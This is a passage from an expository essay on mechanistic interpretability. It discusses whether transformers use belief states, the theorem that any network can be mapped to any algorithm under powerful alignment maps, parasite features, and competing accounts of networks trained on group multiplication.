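The linear fit is a kind of probe, so it can't show that the transformer uses the beliefs. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the transformer carries out belief updates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They changed its activations to represent a different belief and checked whether its forecast changed accordingly. They compared ordinary regression with DAS and with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and chose the penalty size that made the interventions work best.

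| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the output. It had put over 90% of its weight on a direction in which the activations barely vary. The other two methods found planes that did control the output, though the triangle was visibly distorted in both. The transformer therefore does use something like the beliefs, but the most accurate picture of them came from directions it doesn't use. Because beliefs and next-symbol forecasts are so closely linked in Mess3, we can't determine from this experiment which of the two the transformer uses.

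In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in six open language models not trained on such sources. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, 30 of which they had designed. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief than next-symbol forecasts could explain. When the researchers replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the output moved towards the new belief's forecast. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect.

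The next-symbol forecast is a linear function of the belief, so these interventions might work only by changing the forecast. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs without changing the next-symbol forecast. They detected these changes in later layers but couldn't establish that the changes affected predictions further ahead. The theory concerns information about the whole future, but the evidence that networks use such information still covers only the next symbol.

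Some models don't seem to use the beliefs that can be read from their activations. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) could read beliefs from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing the whole activation vector at a position didn't change the output as predicted. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes stricter tests, which require a network's supposed states to predict transitions on new data and to respond correctly to interventions.

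### Whose states they are

Another objection is that causal states belong to the source of the data, not to the network. Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal without using any facts about the transformer. This made their test convincing, but it would be strange if the transformer's own computation could be calculated that way. A table listing the correct forecast for every input would have the same causal states. The choice of hidden states may also seem arbitrary, since infinitely many sets of hidden states and transition rules can produce the same symbols.

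The arbitrariness is the easier problem. Shai and colleagues reply that every source can be represented in a standard way, by its probabilities for all possible futures, whichever hidden states describe it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes a similar idea in reinforcement learning, where a state is defined by what it predicts. Simplex (2025), a research organisation where Shai works, reports that networks represent states of this kind even for sources that no finite set of ordinary hidden states could produce.

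We could answer the main objection by applying the definition to the network itself. Two inputs would belong to the same causal state if the network made the same predictions after every possible continuation. *Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, an informal post, similarly suggests that two patterns of firing in a brain are different computational states only if they constrain the brain's future differently. These causal states would depend on the network alone, so they are a plausible candidate for structure-immanent computation. But they would depend only on the network's outputs, so two networks that always gave the same outputs would have the same causal states, even if they worked differently inside.

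### Which steps lead to the beliefs

Suppose a device receives the four objects in Geiger and colleagues' equality task one at a time. After three objects, the answer depends only on the fourth object and on whether the number of 1s so far is even, so there are two causal states. A device that counts 1s needs to remember only whether the count is even. A device that compares pairs has to remember whether the first pair matched and what the third object was, which gives four combinations. The definition groups these four combinations into the same two causal states, so it specifies what any successful device must keep track of, but not which algorithm the device uses.

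Defenders can reply that the theory helps researchers find the algorithm when they combine it with facts about the network's architecture. The update rule works through the symbols in order, whereas attention handles all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how attention could approximate the rule on Mess3. It could start from the belief an observer would have before seeing any symbols, and then add a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one the observer had seen:

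```
Pr(state now) + sum over past symbols of [ Pr(state now | that symbol) − Pr(state now) ]
```

If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the correction for a symbol n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. For x = 0.15, each step back multiplies it by 0.55. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the attention weights declined in this way. The activations after attention formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which looks quite different from the fractal of correct beliefs. The MLP block then stretched and compressed the first fractal into roughly the shape of the second, although Piotrowski and colleagues couldn't fully describe this step.

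They also explained why transformers with a single attention head (one set of attention weights) performed worse when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so the corrections have to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Adding a second head solved the problem. This is much better evidence for an algorithm than a linear fit to the final beliefs, but it comes from checking the network's weights and intermediate activations, as proponents of the causal view recommend.

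Dai and colleagues think that pretrained language models predict from a limited number of recent symbols instead of continually updating a belief. In their experiments, a predictor that works this way matched the models' behaviour and the effects of interventions better than a belief-updating predictor did. A one-layer transformer they trained on a single source had output weights almost identical to those of a predictor that uses the last eight symbols. Balcells and colleagues interpret their results as approximate belief updating, but their main model's forecasts were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five symbols.

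If older symbols quickly stop mattering, a short window gives nearly the correct belief, so a linear fit can hardly distinguish a predictor that updates its belief from one that uses only recent symbols. The source with states A and B would separate them more clearly. After 011111, the source must be in B and the next symbol must be 1. A predictor that updates its belief predicts 1 with certainty, while one that uses only the last four symbols, 1111, gives 1 a probability of two-thirds.

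## Whether every network implements every algorithm

The causal definition of implementation can distinguish two procedures that give the same answers, such as comparing pairs and counting ones, but only relative to a class C of allowed translations. Geiger and colleagues left the choice of C open. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if C includes every reversible translation, then under five assumptions any network implements any algorithm for the task it performs.

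This result is more serious than Putnam's. His rock matched an automaton only on a single run, but the new theorem also covers interventions and gives each of the algorithm's variables a separate part of the translated network. It therefore meets the kind of requirement that Chalmers introduced so that rocks and walls would not count as computing. Geiger and colleagues describe it as an even stronger triviality argument.

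### The five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues call the translation an alignment map, and it works on each layer separately. The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. Every layer therefore keeps all the information in the input.
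3. At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits in the network. Each variable can have its own unit, the order of the layers respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit left over.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The fourth and fifth assumptions limit what "any algorithm" means. An algorithm for a task must also give the right answer on every input, so it must have the same input-output function as the network. The theorem doesn't imply that a network trained on the equality task plays chess, or that a network with two hidden layers carries out a procedure with three intermediate steps, each depending on the one before. The closest earlier result is Chalmers's proof that a system with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every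 automaton with the same input-output behaviour. In the theorem, the second assumption provides the record.

Many real networks come close to satisfying these assumptions. A language model's possible inputs are countable because they are finite strings of tokens. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. Two different inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight had one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of taking that value. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because the last layer may be too small, so that some tokens can never be the most likely one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this seldom happens in practice.

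The thirteen-unit network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because its hidden units are all 0 on four different inputs. This is why it couldn't be interpreted as counting ones, even with a reversible map. Discarding information rules out some algorithms. The theorem applies to so many networks because they tend to keep information they don't need.

### Building the map by hand

We can illustrate the proof with the earlier network that copies the four objects into a hidden layer and works out the whole answer in one last step. We want to show that it counts the ones, although no unit holds a count.

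We number the sixteen inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so (1,1,0,0) is 12 and (1,1,0,1) is 13. Our map translates the hidden activations for input n into new coordinates, the first two of which both equal n. We treat the first coordinate as the algorithm's count, so 12 stands for "two ones" and 13 for "three ones". No intervention changes the second coordinate, so it remains a record of the input.

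Without an intervention, the map translates the activations and then translates them back, so the network gives its usual output. Now we take (1,1,0,1) as the base and (1,1,0,0) as the source. The interchange intervention changes the first coordinate to 12 and leaves the second at 13. No input produces the pair (12,13), so we can choose which activations the map turns it into. The algorithm now has a count of two, which is even, so its output is "yes". We therefore choose activations that make the network output "yes", such as a slightly altered copy of those for (1,1,0,0).

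We can deal with all 16 × 15 = 240 mismatched pairs in this way. To keep the map reversible, we only have to avoid using the same activations twice, which is easy because activations are real numbers and a small enough change to them doesn't alter a clear answer. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, is then 100%.

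The same network also counts as implementing an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. For that algorithm, the pair (12,13) means replacing the first object of (1,1,0,1) with the first object of (1,1,0,0). Both first objects are 1, so the answer should stay "no", and we choose activations that give that answer. Only our choices for the mismatched pairs differ between the two cases.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Countably many inputs allow only countably many interventions, while uncountably many activations produce each answer, so there are always unused activations left. Sutter and colleagues compare the result to extreme overfitting, because the map requires complete information about the network and its hidden states. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited sample of inputs, or that a map fitted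 to one sample would work on another.

### Maps that researchers can train

Sutter and colleagues first trained networks on a version of hierarchical equality in which each object is a list of four numbers. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of new examples correctly. They tested three algorithms. One compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, another stores only the result for the first pair, and the last stores a copy of the first object.

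They also used three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units unchanged, so they searched for the best group of units for each variable. The linear map is essentially the rotation that DAS uses. The non-linear map is a neural network designed to be reversible. For each algorithm, they fitted the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the scores for both comparison algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the comparisons were easier to find earlier in the network. With the non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The choice of map can therefore change a researcher's conclusion about where a network stores a variable.

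The researchers then tested untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex map, the algorithm that compares both pairs reached an IIA of over 80% at the first hidden layer, where guessing would give about 50%. The scores of simpler maps rose as training went on.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. To check whether the network had lost the first object's identity, Sutter and colleagues tested 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same hidden activations. Nine further repetitions gave the same result. But some inputs had very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different results. The activations still contained the first object's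 identity, but a map would have to magnify tiny differences to use it.

When fitted to only 1,000 interventions, the non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on those interventions. When fitted to the full set, it never got above 55%, even on the examples used to fit it. The map had enough capacity to store 1,000 separate cases, but not the full set.

Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, and they cite this as a sign of how contrived such maps are. Training did fail to find these maps for the algorithm that copies the first object, but it found maps with high scores for the other two algorithms and for the language models below.

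The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models released at many sizes and stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

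Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned it. With random weights, models of all sizes reached a perfect IIA. The two small models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed these models' activations into a narrow range of directions, which would make the information harder to extract with the map.

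They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to acquire the skill at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

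### How a network can "implement" what it cannot do

In the untrained equality network, the hidden layer encodes the four objects in scrambled form. The alignment map is itself a neural network, and it can be trained to compare the first pair of objects using this encoding. The researcher then replaces the result of that comparison with the result from another input and runs the map backwards. This produces activations that the untrained network happens to turn into the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map does the comparison, the network only has to preserve its input and have some activations that lead to each answer.

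These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained network doesn't meet the fifth assumption. Such a network can't pass every possible interchange intervention, because when the base and the source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the network's wrong answer remains. But two randomly chosen inputs are rarely the same, so an experiment can produce a very high IIA for a network that gets ordinary inputs wrong. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't help with a network that solves the task by a different procedure.

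Testing on new inputs helps in some cases. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map for the language models on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, apparently because the map had learned to handle particular names. But the map for the untrained equality network still worked on new random objects. A map that has learned to compare objects generalises to new ones just as a trained network would, so success on new inputs doesn't show whether the network or the map does the comparison.

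### Allowing only simple maps

The simplest remedy is to go back to linear maps. A linear map can't tell whether two arbitrary bits are equal, so it can't do the comparison itself. In the Pythia experiment, the scores for linear maps also roughly followed the model's progress. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may partly learn the task.

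A strict linear rule may also miss variables that a network really uses. Geiger and colleagues discuss some cases, and Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can find a plane that contains a circle, but the causal definition also allows variables that only a non-linear map could find. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss these variables, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

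Another remedy is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to predict a property that the network's own processing has not made available. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, in which every word gets a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. If a probe for parts of speech is accurate but does equally well on random labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

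Researchers can test alignment maps in a similar way, by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer map fails this random-network control because its score was nearly perfect before training began. The one-layer map passes because its score became perfect only after the model had learned something. The control can therefore show that a kind of map is too powerful, but a map that passes may still not have found the variables the model uses. Training may have made some information easier to extract without the model using it as the algorithm requires.

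Other researchers plotted probes' accuracy against their complexity, or measured how short a description of a property's values could be, given the activations and counting the probe as part of the description. All these methods show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but none determines how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered a more principled answer in a 2011 essay on computational complexity and philosophy. He considered the claim that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way of translating chess positions into states of the water and those states back into moves. A program that did the translation would have to choose the moves itself. Aaronson therefore suggested comparing the best program that can consult the waterfall with the best program that can't. If the waterfall doesn't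 make the task easier, it contributes nothing to the chess.

This idea explains what is wrong with the untrained network. A map that has to compare the objects could work just as well directly on the input, so the untrained network doesn't make the map any simpler. After training, a much simpler map is enough, and the difference in complexity between the two maps is a rough measure of what the network contributes.

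Counting the work done by the map also supports the common reaction to M*, the circuit whose variables D₁ and D₂ record the first comparison and the final answer. To obtain the second comparison from M*, the map must check whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. Anyone could obtain it from the input by checking whether the third and fourth objects are equal. Both take one comparison, so M* has done none of the work of comparing the second pair. This criterion excludes M* without banning all non-linear maps.

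Aaronson's argument is harder to apply to most trained networks. Complexity theory usually concerns how the computing resources a task needs grow with the size of the input, but a trained network has a fixed size. Researchers would have to use another measure, such as the number of layers or parameters in the map, and different measures may rank the same maps differently. If a network makes a task only slightly easier, the argument also leaves unclear whether the network implements the algorithm or only helps with it.

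### Accepting the result

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition of implementation, because they argue that even a strange map lets a researcher control the network and answer counterfactual questions about it correctly. Excluding strange maps would require a further principle, such as a theory of natural properties or an independent theory of what internal states represent.

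Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem of Sutter and colleagues with results in control theory that sound more welcome. The best known is that any system that regulates another well must contain a model of it. These results also let us infer internal structure from successful behaviour, and they place no limit on how strange the correspondence between that structure and the regulated system may be. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for explaining in what sense a network implements any given algorithm.

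The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm much less informative. For a network that satisfies the assumptions, the claim follows from the network being big enough and giving the right answers, and researchers could establish both without looking at its activations. It would be true both that the network compares pairs and that it counts ones, and a reader couldn't tell from this which description to rely on.

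Geiger and colleagues therefore use standards of good explanation to separate useful claims of implementation from useless ones, as they did with M*. This keeps the practical distinction between good and bad maps, but the word "implements" no longer expresses it. A researcher who reports that a network implements an algorithm would also have to say that the map is a good one and explain why.

### Joining two unrelated directions

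The problems described so far come from maps that are too powerful. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who use only linear maps can't ignore the theorem either, and begins with a thought experiment about grammar.

In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not in gender. Suppose a language model handles this correctly, and one direction in its activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

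A rotation can nevertheless make gender appear to control the verb. We can choose some numbers to see how. Let g be the gender neuron and n the position along the number direction, with the verb singular if n is below zero and plural if it is above. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so let n be −0.5 for both. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces g and n with two new coordinates, which are as follows if we leave out a constant factor:

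```
u = g + n        v = n − g
```

The supposed gender variable is u, and an interchange intervention swaps it between runs while keeping v fixed.

| Run | u | v | g after rotating back | n after rotating back | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the man" | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | singular |
| "the woman" | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | singular |
| "the man", with u from "the woman" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | plural |
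| "the woman", with u from "the man" | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | singular |

The verb becomes plural when the researcher gives a masculine sentence the feminine value, and stays singular when a feminine sentence gets the masculine value. The swap has an effect only because the rotation moved part of the difference in g over to n. The neuron that carries the gender has no outgoing connections, even though the results make it look as if the model gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

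Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the two have no causal connection when the model runs normally. In the example, the swap works like this:

```
new n = old n + c × (source g − base g)
```

For the rotation above, c is ½, the largest value any angle gives. If n had started at −1.5, the swap would have raised it only to −0.5, and the verb would have stayed singular. A linear map that can also stretch can make c as large as necessary.

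Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join any two such directions if the inputs form clusters that are tight and far enough apart. Their condition is

```
gap / spread  >  (max + steer) / (2 × disc)
```

On the right, max is the furthest any ordinary input lies along the steering direction, and steer is how far along it an input must be to guarantee the desired output, so an input may have to move by max + steer to change sides. The two clusters are at least 2 × disc apart along the discriminative direction, so the right-hand side is the value of c that is large enough in every case. On the left, spread is the width of a cluster, and gap is the shortest distance from an ordinary input to the steering threshold. Swapping values within a cluster can move an input by up to c × spread, and the condition keeps this below gap so that the output doesn't change by accident.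 Neither side depends on whether the network ever uses one direction to set the other. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for rotations alone.

### Parasite features in trained models

Sutter and colleagues looked for such variables in existing models, without adding any neurons. They used a map only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. It rotates all the activations and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, one of which they intervened on.

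For the first experiment, they wrote single-clause sentences with singular subjects and trained the map to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs in Pythia-1B. They measured how much more probable the new verb form became relative to the original one. The interventions had strong effects across layers. Rotations alone had some effect but couldn't consistently align gender with number. The map worked best in layer 4. There, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane the map had found and recorded the effect on the verb. Gender varied along one diagonal of the plane and number along the other.

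For comparison, they used the same kind of map on ordinary agreement, in which the subject's number does control the verb. The intervention worked best in layer 2, where it scored 4.3 on their measure. In that plane, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the input's own position predicted the output, as one would expect if the model used the variable.

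The gender experiment shows that the problem is real, but it would hardly mislead anyone, because no researcher would propose that the model uses this algorithm, and the model's ordinary answers are wrong for every feminine subject. The second experiment is more realistic. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the units add up to more than 9, and an existing benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that a language model has a variable for this. 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so an intervention that copies the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

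The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible map yielded a variable that changed the tens digit as predicted and worked best in layer 20. A researcher could easily have reported that the model carries the one and that rotations had been too restrictive to reveal it.

The plane in layer 20 had the same layout as in the gender experiment. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other added or subtracted ten. To see whether the model needed the plane, the researchers removed it from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials where they removed a random plane instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% ± 0.13. Removing the supposed carry lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a random plane, but the model still added almost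 perfectly without it.

Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal test isn't conclusive, but together with the layout of the plane it is strong evidence. The same kind of map could also use the presence of a carry to change answers by numbers other than ten, which no theory of carrying predicts. The variable the map found is therefore probably not Llama's carry variable, though Llama may still have one.

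The researchers also made a sentence's sentiment appear to depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment, and they found the gender-to-verb link in other models. These cases suggest that suitable pairs of directions are common. A high IIA under a nearly rotational map can therefore occur even if the model never uses the variable as the algorithm does.

### The earlier dispute about illusions

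A related argument had already taken place over linear maps. According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that also combines two directions: one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that can change the output but doesn't separate the inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between the two changes the output through the dormant one. In the example above, this would correspond to an n that was 0 on every ordinary sentence. Makelov and colleagues called such interventions unfaithful because they rely on the null space, the part of the activations that has no effect on what follows.

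Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space does not prove an illusion. For example, a network might write the result of a comparison to two units, only one of which the next layer reads. The direction along which the result varies then includes a unit that does nothing. Swapping values along this direction is still a legitimate way to change the result, because the unit that the next layer reads already carried it.

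The reply is convincing within its limits, and it suggests how the two kinds of case differ. The part that affects the output varies with the comparison on ordinary inputs in Wu's kind of case, whereas in Makelov's it doesn't vary with the inputs until someone intervenes. It doesn't matter whether an idle unit also takes part in the swap.

Parasite features don't depend on the null space, so Wu's reply doesn't rule them out. The steering direction need not be dormant. The gender direction may affect other things the model does, and the number direction is active in ordinary sentences. The altered activations may also look like ones the model produces on other inputs, so a researcher who checks only for unusual activations could miss the problem. The variable is spurious because the steering direction doesn't follow the feature unless someone intervenes.

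This is still not a complete test. Sutter and colleagues require the two directions to be "causally independent" but don't define this formally. They offer two signs that should usually be enough: the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, or moving along one doesn't change the effect of the other. The first sign is easy to apply to gender and verb number in English, but it helps much less with a carry and a tens digit, because they are related in any correct method of addition. For addition, the researchers had to rely on the geometry of the plane and on what happened when they removed it.

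## Whether a network implements one algorithm or many

Even if researchers rejected every map that itself performs the network's computation, several algorithms might still pass their tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this possibility using the statistical concept of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if data could determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, an interpretability method is identifiable if its tests leave only one explanation of a given behaviour. The paper checks this on networks small enough for a computer to try the candidates one by one. Its maps are simple, since every variable is 0 or 1 and a map only specifies which activations count as each value.

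### Searching a small network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Interpretability researchers usually either look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its units do, or start from an algorithm and look for where the network might implement it, as in distributed alignment search.

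To test the circuit-first approach, the researchers ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, layer by layer, keeping a label only if the unit's activation was consistent with the labels of the units feeding into it. The circuits had 536 acceptable sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in total. To test the algorithm-first approach, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for units where interchange interventions always had the predicted effect. Both algorithms met this test perfectly, with 159 different mappings between them and the network.

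A unit that adds two binary inputs computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 count as the same value, and AND if 0 and 1 do. Suppose an XOR network has three hidden units. The first is this adding unit, the second is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the third is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The network subtracts twice the second unit and twice the third from the first, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

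| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two descriptions of the network are right for every input. If we label the first unit OR, the output is 1 when that unit is on and the other two are off. If we label it AND, the output is 1 when all three units are off.

An intervention can distinguish them. Suppose exactly one input is 1 and we change the first unit from 1 to 0. Under the AND label, this changes nothing, so the output should still be 1, but it becomes 0. The circuit-first search checked only whether labels were consistent with the network's ordinary activity, which helps explain why so many labels passed. However, the 159 mappings had also passed intervention tests.

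These totals exaggerate the disagreement because the paper counts two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. For example, the thirteen-unit network gives the same answers without the last two units of its second hidden layer, so the full network and the reduced one would count as two perfect circuits, though both carry out the same two-step comparison. If a network contains two copies of a procedure, an explanation that describes only one copy is incomplete, but it doesn't contradict an explanation that describes the other. The result that two different algorithms passed in the same network is harder to explain away.

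As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search, excluding networks for which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't narrow the options to one either.

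Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each gate. A language model performs many tasks, so it may be less ambiguous than these networks, but that is speculation. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

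### Matrices or cosets

Two research groups reached different conclusions about networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task. The task comes from group theory. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to identify the single rearrangement, ab, that is equivalent to doing both. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

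Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. In group theory, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. (This has nothing to do with a state being about something.) The proposed algorithm has three steps:

```
1. look up the matrices        ρ(a), ρ(b)
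2. multiply them               ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)
3. score each answer c         trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)
```

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. The traces for two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The weights that encode the inputs used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as those two representations need. The researchers could also recover the product matrix ρ(ab) from the hidden units almost without error. Removing the hidden activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the activity that corresponded to ρ(a) and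 ρ(b) made no difference.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the networks use cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

One of their example units tests for this coset. It uses the codes 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places. It adds the code of the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1, and subtracts the code of the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 5. Suppose the first moves object 1 to place 2. If the second fills place 5 from place 2, object 1 ends up in place 5 and the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second fills place 5 from place 3, the result is 2 − 0 = 2, and the unit is active, which shows that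 object 1 does not end up in place 5. But if the second fills place 5 from place 1, the result is 2 − 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs other units to detect this case. Together, the 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identify any rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues found that in more than 99% of hidden units, activations varied less within the cosets of some smaller group than overall. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

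They also argued that the networks' scores match the traces because the networks count how many cosets ab and c have in common. For the larger of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' network, the trace in the third step is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The trace is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer with two objects swapped, while the number of shared cosets is 5 and 3, respectively. The two accounts therefore predict the same pattern of scores, so no study of the outputs could have shown which was right.

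### What settled the dispute

Stander and colleagues based their case partly on interventions. Their account correctly predicted, for example, that reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden units would ruin the network, since the codes would no longer cancel, while reversing both signs would do no harm. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups that could provide useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

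| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearranging five objects | Accuracy, adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results were much the same. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they gave it little specific support, because networks that work differently respond to them the same way.

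Wu and colleagues found that Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how ReLU units multiply matrices, and that Stander and colleagues hadn't explained how the codes in different units were related or exactly how the active units affected the scores. Wu and colleagues examined the weights more closely and found a structure that both groups had missed. In the simplest case, it consists of five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, one for each place. The matrices permute these points just as the rearrangements permute the objects. The network also learns a direction in this space, and each point's position along it gives the code for the corresponding place. Importantly, all 25 pairs of places use the same direction and therefore the same codes.

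An active unit indicates that the combined rearrangement doesn't move a certain object to a certain place, and it lowers the score of every answer that does. Five of the 25 pairs can affect any given answer, one for each object. Before ReLU, their five sums add up to zero, because the code of each place is added once and subtracted once. For the right answer, all five sums are zero, so its score isn't lowered. For a wrong answer, some are not zero, so at least one must be positive and lower the score. The right answer therefore always wins, provided the five codes are different. If each unit had its own codes, all the sums for a wrong answer could be negative. ReLU would turn them into zeros, and the wrong answer would tie with the right one.

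This account also solved the puzzle of why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs only five points and therefore 25 units, while the other needs ten points and 100 units.

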